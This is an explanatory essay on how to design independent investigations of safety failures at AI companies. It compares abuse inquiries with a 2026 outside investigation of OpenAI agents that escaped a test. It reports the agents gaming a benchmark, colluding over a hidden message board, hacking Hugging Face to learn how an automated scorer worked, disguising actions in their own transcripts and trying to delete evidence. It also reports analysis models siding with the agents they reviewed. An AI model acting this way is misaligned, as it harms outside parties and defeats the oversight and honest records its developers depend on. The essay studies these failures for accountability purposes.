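# Designing independent investigations of safety failures inside AI companies

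## What an independent investigation is, and why abuse inquiries bear on AI companies

An independent investigation is a fact-finding inquiry by people whom the organisation being investigated cannot direct, reward or silence. Boards, regulators and legislatures order one after a serious failure, usually when outsiders no longer trust the organisation's own account. Sports bodies, universities and churches have been through many such inquiries into the sexual abuse of children, but the practice is new for AI companies.

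In July 2026, agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line.) Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before its staff knew whose model had attacked them. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the model as its own. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and the models themselves. The incident raised the question of who can establish what happened inside an AI company when that company holds nearly all the evidence.

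"Independent" is a matter of degree, and organisations use the word loosely. USA Gymnastics, the sport's national governing body, has counted "at least six independent investigations" into the abuse committed by its former team doctor, Larry Nassar. Its list includes investigations by a law firm, congressional committees, the Indiana Attorney General and a Texas county. All of these investigators were outside USA Gymnastics, but the US Olympic Committee, whose own conduct was in question, appointed the law firm. The firm could also only ask for documents, whereas Congress and the state authorities could demand them.

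### Kinds of inquiry

Several other kinds of inquiry can surround the same failure, and none of them does quite the same job.

| Kind of inquiry | Purpose | Powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Establish what happened and why, for people outside the organisation | The organisation's consent, or legal powers where a statute grants them | A report of findings, usually public |
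| Internal review | Let management understand and repair the failure | Management's authority over its own staff and records | A report that management owns |
| Audit | Compare practice with a stated standard | Access under a contract or a law | An opinion on compliance |
| Pre-release model evaluation | Estimate what a model can do, and how it tends to behave, before launch | Whatever access to the model the developer grants | Test results |
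| Criminal inquiry | Decide whether to charge someone with a crime | Warrants, subpoenas, arrest | Charges, or a closed file |
| Civil lawsuit | Decide a claimant's demand for money or a court order | Court-ordered disclosure of evidence | A judgment or a settlement |

The Hugging Face attack drew in most of these within four months. OpenAI ran an internal review and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Such advisers do not make a review independent, because management still sets their task, decides what to do with their findings, and may keep those findings private. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate incidents but does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the results. In one case described in *What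 Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to recorded AI incidents, the chief executive of the design-software company Figma launched a review of an AI feature over suspected copying of designs, and the company never fully disclosed the findings.

Audits and evaluations differ from investigations in what they examine. A compliance auditor starts from a standard written in advance, as the auditing firm Baker Tilly did in 2017 when it checked whether American sports bodies complied with SafeSport, the Olympic movement's athlete-protection programme. An investigator starts from an event and may find that no standard covered it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, less than two weeks before copies of that model took part in the attack. Evaluators at that stage can only estimate what a model might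 do, because there is no event yet to reconstruct.

Criminal and civil proceedings have stronger powers than an independent investigation but address a narrower question. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Police ordinarily stay silent to protect a possible prosecution, and they need not explain a decision to drop one. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, seeking court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A lawsuit can force documents into the open, but the parties can also settle and agree to say nothing. In December 2016, USA Gymnastics reached such a settlement with one of Nassar's victims, on terms that purported to stop her from speaking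 about the abuse itself.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation was consent-based, meaning that the organisation under investigation chose what to hand over and could have stopped cooperating. The alternative is an investigation with compulsory powers, the legal authority to demand documents, testimony or entry, usually by subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) used such a power to order OpenAI to appear and produce records about the same events.

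### Parties and stages

Four parties matter in any investigation: the commissioning body, which appoints the investigator and sets the task; the investigator; the organisation under inquiry; and the people harmed. The commissioning body may be a board committee, a regulator or a legislature. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a legislative example, a Republican-led Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Trouble often begins when one body has two of these roles. OpenAI invited the outside researchers and was also the subject of their work. In the Nassar case, the US Olympic Committee likewise commissioned an investigation in which it was a subject. Nassar's survivors declined to speak to its investigators, partly because they doubted the investigators' independence.

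An investigation begins with a trigger, such as a complaint, a newspaper story or an alarm in a monitoring system. Someone should immediately preserve the evidence by freezing relevant records, logs and models so that nobody deletes or alters them. The commissioning body then appoints an investigator and writes the terms of reference, which set out the questions, dates, powers and reporting duties. The investigator gathers documents and testimony and makes findings. Publication comes next, sometimes after redaction (the removal of text from the report). The last stage is follow-through, which covers what the organisation does about the findings and recommendations, and who checks that work.

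Delay between these stages matters a good deal. The *Indianapolis Star* printed accusations against Nassar on 12 September 2016. That November, the chief executive of USA Gymnastics ordered staff to remove all records concerning Nassar from the national team's training ranch. The Olympic Committee's board did not engage a law firm, Ropes & Gray, until 2 February 2018, almost seventeen months after the article. The firm's report, McPhee and Dowden (2018), *The Constellation of Factors Underlying Larry Nassar's Abuse of Athletes*, followed that December. OpenAI moved much faster. It agreed terms with its outside investigators eight days after naming its models, and they published within a month. But a quick investigation is less thorough. METR's own proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, allows weeks or months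 for a full investigation and treats a quick, narrow one as a first step.

### The abuse cases

Larry Nassar, the US national gymnastics team's doctor and a physician at Michigan State University, sexually abused well over 400 children and young adults over about thirty years. McPhee and Dowden investigated what officials of USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee knew and did about the abuse.

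In 2012, a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Pennsylvania State University, of abusing ten boys. The university's trustees hired Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to find out how its leaders had handled earlier reports about Sandusky.

Inquiries in many countries have investigated abuse in the Catholic Church. In the United States, the bishops commissioned researchers at John Jay College to count accusations against priests, while a Pennsylvania grand jury used subpoenas to obtain the files of six dioceses.

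A statutory public inquiry in England and Wales reported on the Church of England in 2020. In 2024 Keith Makin, a reviewer appointed by the church, reported on John Smyth, a barrister who had beaten boys and young men he met through Christian camps.

In 2021, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, voted for an inquiry into how its Executive Committee had handled reports of abuse. The consulting firm Guidepost Solutions published the results in 2022.

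### The argument for comparison

The reasoning that connects these cases to AI companies can be set out as premises.

1. The organisation under inquiry holds most of the records.
2. It faces legal and reputational loss if those records look bad.
3. It can often choose its investigator and the terms.
4. Under these conditions investigations go wrong in known ways: records vanish, questions narrow, reports stay private.
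5. AI companies meet the same conditions.
6. AI investigations will therefore tend to go wrong in the same ways, unless somebody designs against it.

The claims about AI companies are the easiest to support. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that regulations and standards typically make the firms that develop, provide or deploy AI systems mainly responsible for monitoring them, using the operational data they can access. Wijk and colleagues could request datasets from OpenAI but could not search its infrastructure themselves. The California suit exposes OpenAI to possible legal loss. The evidence on who chooses the investigator comes from an OpenAI spokesperson, who responded to the suit partly by pointing out that the company had "commissioned and published a separate independent report".

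The argument depends on whether the conditions cause the failures. The Nassar case shows fairly clearly how they might. McPhee and Dowden concluded that neither sports body purposefully sought to harm athletes, but that both acted to protect their institutional interests at the direction of their chief executives. Two senior Olympic officials each deleted the one email that named Nassar. In this account, the abuse could continue without anyone wanting it to, because the people who decided whether to disclose it were also the people disclosure would hurt. One case cannot support a general claim, but the others help because the institutions differ so much. Catholic bishops govern their dioceses, Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, and a university answers to trustees. Where similar failures occur in all of them, the conditions they share are a better explanation than any one form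 of government.

Whether AI companies already show the pattern is disputed. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says its effort to understand the incident was extensive and transparent. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

### Where AI cases differ

Abuse inquiries try to establish who knew what, and when, and usually somebody did know. After an AI failure, it is possible that nobody knows the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI's best explanation was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have done harm in combination. Interviewing every employee under oath would not have established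 the cause. The paper sorts possible causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request). Investigators need logs and access to the system to test for these. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data.

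Even the nature of an AI system's act can be unclear, in a way that the assault of a child is not. A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI system knowingly acts against what its developers or users intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone does not prove one, since the model may have had a benign reason. An investigator's level of access affects how much of this doubt they can remove. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows a single scenario through each stage of an inquiry and shows that it supports different conclusions at different levels of access. Technical complexity thus adds to the company's advantage over the investigator, which makes the comparison with abuse cases more worrying, if anything.

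Sports officials and their lawyers withheld information largely by citing attorney-client privilege, the legal right to keep communications with one's lawyers confidential. The client may waive that right. An AI company can also claim trade secrets, arguing that publication would reveal its methods to competitors. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it redacted some context about how it trained the main model in the attack. The claim may well be sound, but outsiders have little means of checking it.

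Abuse inquiries and AI investigations also differ in who may tamper with the records. People removed the files on Nassar, and prosecutors could pursue them for it. A Texas grand jury indicted the former chief executive of USA Gymnastics for tampering with evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents interfered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined (each a record of one agent's actions and, where kept, its written reasoning) contained actions that the agents had disguised. All the instances they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Evidence at an AI company therefore has to be protected from the model as well as the staff.

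Abuse inquiries offer little guidance on what should trigger an investigation at an AI company, because survivors and journalists so often supplied the trigger. Nearly 200 women and girls confronted Nassar in court in early 2018, and the Olympic Committee hired its investigators in those same weeks. An agent that fakes a result inside a company may injure nobody who could come forward, so the trigger will often have to come from the company's own monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and invented results. Even when there was an identifiable victim, Hugging Face, the link to OpenAI was slow to emerge. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI first wrote to the platform as a customer worried about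 its own data.

Finally, investigators of AI failures face a stronger conflict between learning from a failure and assigning blame for it. Aviation and medicine collect reports of accidents and near-misses to find causes, and people report more freely when they do not expect punishment. The Nassar investigators expressly sought accountability and had no mandate to recommend reforms. The prospect of blame also limited what they could learn, since the former chief executive of USA Gymnastics cited privilege and refused to discuss the missing records. An engineer who expects a lawsuit has the same reason to stay quiet. But an inquiry that only gathers lessons could pass over executives who ignored warnings, and California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings.

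### Which failures come to light

The abuse cases are not a random sample, because they include only failures that a newspaper, a prosecutor or a group of survivors forced into public view and that somebody then described in a published report. Schools that dismissed an abuser after the first complaint left no such report, and neither did organisations that buried their complaints for good. The cases can therefore show in detail how investigations go wrong, but not how often they do, or how many quiet internal reviews worked well.

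The public record on AI has the same gap. *What Comes After Harm?* found formal investigations in 357 recorded incidents, about a third of its sample; government bodies led 220 of them, media organisations 77 and AI companies 72. Public incident databases draw mainly on press reports and voluntary disclosures, so the count would exclude any review a company kept private. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) suggests how much may be missing. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's investigators that agents had escaped its control during tests more than 80 times, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases.

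## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026

On 7 July 2026, researchers at OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages for the others in an internal software store that they all used.

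Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

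About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists several earlier signs that OpenAI missed. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

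### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed on an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, making six days over three visits.

The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release or only for testing?
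2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to their behaviour?

All other questions were out of scope. The investigators could not ask whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's internal inquiry and its planned remedies. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

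These seven questions are almost entirely about the agents, whereas abuse inquiries focus mainly on what the people in charge knew and did. Nobody asked which OpenAI employees had seen the early warnings, or why the company restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after an outage caused by the agents had set off a security investigation.

The first six questions closely follow a list that METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the benchmark, and the answer is useful. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and large budgets let some of them run for days. Forlini reports a similar finding from OpenAI's own review, in which the hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Still, other people made the benchmark, while the excluded question was about OpenAI's own training work. An impossible task may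 explain why the agents tried to cheat, but not why a model would attack another company to do so.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. This is unlikely to have swayed METR much, because the investigators used the access for the analysis and METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's need for OpenAI's future cooperation was a more serious pressure.

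OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI redacted something, the two sides tried to find wording that would tell readers so. A statement at the start of the report says that, apart from the places marked, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". Readers therefore learn roughly where the gaps are and whether the investigators think they matter, but they can't check this themselves.

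Most of the marked redactions protect technical details, such as the size of the agents' budgets. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' written reasoning. The private version of the report contained more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

Between 1 and 21 August, Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI six versions of their report, and the company replied four times with feedback or redactions. They say they corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own 37-page report before both reports were published on 26 August and had no mandate to check its claims, so they did not verify OpenAI's account.

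### The evidence

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was.

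OpenAI had chosen these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators tested the selection. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. Because the sample was so small, this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to the transcripts. Allowing for some matches the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

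The investigators had written two reports without seeing about 70% of the agents' activity in the attack. They had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying it would need much more time to assemble the rest. The investigators accepted this on condition that they could describe the gap. OpenAI collected a fuller set after the original data turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity.

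The new set held 1,196 transcripts and overlapped with the old one, for a total of about 1,300. OpenAI included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the text marking a message on the main board. Using a simple rule was itself an improvement, because an outsider can work out what such a rule would miss. That is much harder when a company picks out the transcripts that look relevant.

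The extra material changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully disguised some of the actions recorded in their own transcripts. They also learned that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' work was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers on the board. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" during that last visit. A report published after the planned two days would have described the incident less accurately and missed some of the tampering with evidence.

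The investigators could not use the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that day, OpenAI replaced the software store with a clean copy, which erased the messages that agents had left there. This was a reasonable security repair, made before Hugging Face came under attack, but it also destroyed evidence of what the agents had been doing in June. For that period, the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

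They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mostly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. Wijk and colleagues describe the researchers as forthcoming.

### How complete the transcripts were

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their sampling test on the full set. They again drew 100 messages at random, this time from everything sent between 7 and 13 July, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the exact point at which another agent wrote each one. It found that point for 93 messages. For six more it identified an agent that had probably written the message, or had written a script that sent it, but could not find the action. It could not trace one message at all. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so one of these categories is off by one.)

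A sample like this puts a limit on how much could be missing. If a share *m* of all messages came from agents outside the dataset, the chance that a sample of 100 messages includes none of them is (1 − *m*)^100. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3%, so a sample that included none would show, at 95% confidence, that less than about 3% of all messages were missing.

The actual sample had one miss. The calculation then has to include the chance of exactly one:

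(1 − *m*)^100 + 100*m*(1 − *m*)^99 = 0.05

This gives *m* ≈ 4.7%. A stricter test counts a message as missing unless the search found the exact action, which makes seven misses.

| What counts as missing | Misses in 100 | Best estimate of missing share | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a perfect result, for comparison) | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| No agent found for the message | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
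| Exact action not found | 7 | 7% | 12.7% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. Their best estimate is 99%, though the sample alone supports only a little over 95%. Many transcripts have gaps or break off early, so the researchers estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. On the sample alone, that figure could be as low as 87%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' working environments restarted and wiped recent records, puts the loss from restarts at only 3–4%.

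The test has limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. It covers only messages on the main board, although the investigators' scans suggest that the agents' other channels carried a small minority of the traffic. An agent that read the board but rarely wrote to it would hardly affect the result, and the sample can't include messages that agents had deleted.

The last point matters because of the dates OpenAI chose. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, which would have made it fairly easy to alter or delete messages. The investigators saw attempts to delete messages during the period they studied, but none that succeeded. They think later tampering is unlikely, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those later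 days. Because OpenAI left out the compromise of its own systems, the investigators were also less able to vouch for the evidence they had.

Even so, the sampling test is among the best parts of the investigation. It quantified a vague worry about selective disclosure, and OpenAI handed over more in response.

### Using AI to analyse AI evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty years to read full-time. The investigators had only six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and some passages of the transcripts, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those passages.

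The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for the investigation, although the model had itself taken part in the attack. It was a convenient choice because OpenAI supplied it free, switched off the filters that had at first obstructed work on hacking material, and raised the rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. According to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, the researchers themselves warned that relying on AI could weaken their investigation. Greenblatt, only half joking, called it a "slop-vestigation".

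Some of the errors were ordinary. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors favored the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but they add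 that they might not have noticed if one had been.

How much this matters depends on the finding. For example, the analysis agents reconstructed the time of each action, and the investigators tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, although a few estimates were off by hours in stretches with few known times. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions as an outside check. The message-tracing test is also reliable where the search found the exact action, because a person can look at the match.

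Findings about motive are weaker. An analysis agent classified 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 of them. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The overall conclusion is still fairly convincing, because the agents wrote about the scorer constantly and their largest projects were attempts to fool it. I would put less weight on the exact proportions.

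The negative findings depend most on Sol's ability and willingness to notice misconduct by its peers, and they matter a great deal for judging how dangerous the agents were. Sol's scans found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. An early scan for deception had missed the disguised actions. A later one found them in 96 transcripts but overlooked several other cases that the investigators knew about. The scans also produced more output than three people could absorb, and they had little time to read the results of three of the twelve final scans, including one that looked for attempts to evade security checks.

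Having a second model check a sample of Sol's judgements would have helped, because people could then have read the cases on which the two disagreed. A competing developer's model might not have shared Sol's biases, but OpenAI would have had to show a rival its confidential transcripts. It could instead have run an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on its own machines. Even a model weaker than Sol could have done this checking.

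### Criticism of the terms

Jackson and Ford argue that the limits of the investigation were as worrying as its findings. OpenAI had strong financial and institutional interests in the outcome, yet it decided who would investigate and what they would see, and it will decide how to respond to the results. Three people had six days to investigate an incident that began in May. Cotra similarly concluded from the inside that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

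OpenAI gave reasons for several of the limits. It said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's own records support the end date, but the investigators were not allowed to check the start date. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for its redactions, and said it lacked the time and computing power to supply exact times for every action. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

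These reasons are plausible, and Jackson and Ford accept that some limits may have been legitimate. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it also prevented outsiders from testing how the model behaves. A supervised session on isolated machines might have allowed testing while keeping the model contained. The dates fit an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but not one into OpenAI's control of its agents, which had been failing for weeks before and kept failing afterwards.

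OpenAI also did more than it had promised. It twice invited the investigators back to fix weaknesses they had identified, and its own larger test confirmed that its first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. A company trying to hide problems would probably not have done that. But each improvement depended on OpenAI's goodwill. If OpenAI had published after the first visit, the investigators could have objected only in the report, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from it.

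In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR relies on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Few investigators admit to anything like this, and the admission helps readers interpret the report. The pressure would mainly affect tone and emphasis, so a reader can discount the praise for OpenAI's "excellent precedent" without doubting the count of agents. Omissions are harder to assess because the footnote does not identify the judgement calls. Refusing a fee does not solve the problem, since any investigator who needs a company's permission for future inquiries has a reason to be gentle with it.

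### METR's framework and what OpenAI granted

On 28 July, METR had proposed its own standard for such investigations. The table compares that proposal, as The Decoder and Wijk and colleagues describe it, with the terms of the OpenAI investigation.

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part and how their reasoning developed | Granted |
| Look for deception and for collusion between agents | Granted |
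| Examine the safeguards that were active | Excluded |
| Ask whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern | Excluded |
| Ask whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances | Excluded |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Excluded |
| Judge whether the planned remedies would work | Excluded |
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, used for analysis |
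| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the main message board, from the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data, and retrain models without parts of it | Outside the agreed questions |
| Take weeks or months over a full investigation | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |

OpenAI allowed questions about what happened but excluded almost all questions about why it happened and whether it could happen again. The one causal question in scope was about the benchmark. The natural way to answer it would be to give the main model some solvable tasks and some impossible ones, change the budgets, and see when it starts to attack other systems. Without access to the model, the investigators could only infer a cause from what the agents had written.

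On 22 October, METR published the results of a later three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise covers part of the excluded question about safeguards, but it tested the autumn version of the system and does not explain why monitoring failed in July. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no study of how the behaviour originated in training.

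### The Anthropic investigation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three occasions when a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a planned independent review by METR.

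Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR's review began, staff assembling material for it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

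The episode is good evidence for outside investigation, because the company had looked carefully and in public but missed a quarter of the cases until it had to prepare its records for someone else. However, the wider search has the same weakness as the OpenAI investigation, because a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models.

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement for the investigation. On 23 November, almost eleven weeks later, METR's list of publications included no report from the investigation. The OpenAI investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Anthropic investigation is thorough, delayed or stalled, though a longer inquiry may well be a deeper one.

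METR has published other work on Anthropic, under varying terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The review came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. The three reviewers had taken on their task before the announcement and did not have this access. The announcement also set out a test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

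Wider access did not mean that the public saw more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the incident investigation runs on similar terms, METR may learn far more than it did at OpenAI but be able to show readers less of what it learns.

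## Independence: who appoints, pays and can dismiss the investigator

METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI, and Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no shares in the company. Both rules concern money, but an organisation has other ways to influence the people who investigate it. It can choose someone sympathetic, hold out the prospect of more work, control what they look at, or stop the inquiry. Independence is easier to judge when broken into six tests:

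1. Appointment: who chose the investigator?
2. Payment: who pays, and can they withhold the money?
3. Ties: does the investigator have past work, future prospects or friends at the organisation?
4. Direction: who decides what the investigator examines and writes?
5. Dismissal: who can end the inquiry early?
6. Experts: would the specialists on whom the investigator relies pass these tests themselves?

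An investigator can do well on several of these and still fail one that ruins the inquiry.

### Ropes & Gray and the Olympic Committee

The US Olympic Committee engaged Ropes & Gray in February 2018 through a subcommittee of its board. Two former federal prosecutors, Joan McPhee and James Dowden, led the work. Before accepting, they confirmed six conditions with the Committee:

- The firm would give no legal advice to any person or organisation.
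- It would not act as anyone's lawyer.
- Attorney-client privilege would not prevent it from releasing its factual findings.
- The public would receive the complete report.
- Nobody at the Committee, USA Gymnastics or any other organisation could direct the fact-finding or the content of the report.
- The firm had never represented either sports body, and would not represent them in any matter for "an extended period of years" afterwards.

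The first two conditions matter because a lawyer must protect the client's interests, which may conflict with finding out what the client did. At Michigan State University, the public could not tell whether the university's lawyer was investigating it or defending it. Within weeks of firing Nassar in September 2016, the university hired the firm of Patrick Fitzgerald, a former US attorney, and publicly described his work as a review that would lead to prompt action. But the university had hired him to prepare it for lawsuits, and Forsyth (2018) reported in *Status of the Independent Special Counsel’s Investigation into Michigan State University’s Handling* that he produced no written findings.

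Ropes & Gray's conditions deal thoroughly with direction of the investigation and ties to the two sports bodies, but not with appointment, payment or dismissal. The Committee had picked the firm, and none of the conditions would have stopped the Committee from dismissing it. The ban on later work applied only to the two sports bodies, so the firm could still take similar inquiries from other institutions, whose boards might prefer an investigator known for restraint.

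The investigation was also weaker in how its experts were chosen. When the investigators discovered that the Committee had not given them a particular email, the Committee hired the forensic specialists who examined how the email came to be deleted, even though it was the organisation under suspicion. The specialists could not reach a definite conclusion and offered a list of likely scenarios. There is no sign that they biased their work.

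The report was nevertheless hard on the client. McPhee and Dowden found that Scott Blackmun, the Committee's chief executive, had told nobody else there about the allegations in 2015. In early 2018 he also failed to correct a board member who wrongly believed that only the head of security had known Nassar's name. The Committee fired Alan Ashley, its chief of sport performance, after the report came out (Pfund, 2018, *The Collective Failure*). A firm that only wanted to please its client would hardly have written these findings. A sceptic could reply that Blackmun had already left, and that the report listed the board, which had hired the firm, among the groups he had kept uninformed. That account of the board may be accurate, and the report also criticises years of poor governance at the Committee. But the doubt is hard to dispel when a board has chosen its own investigator.

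### Why Nassar's survivors refused

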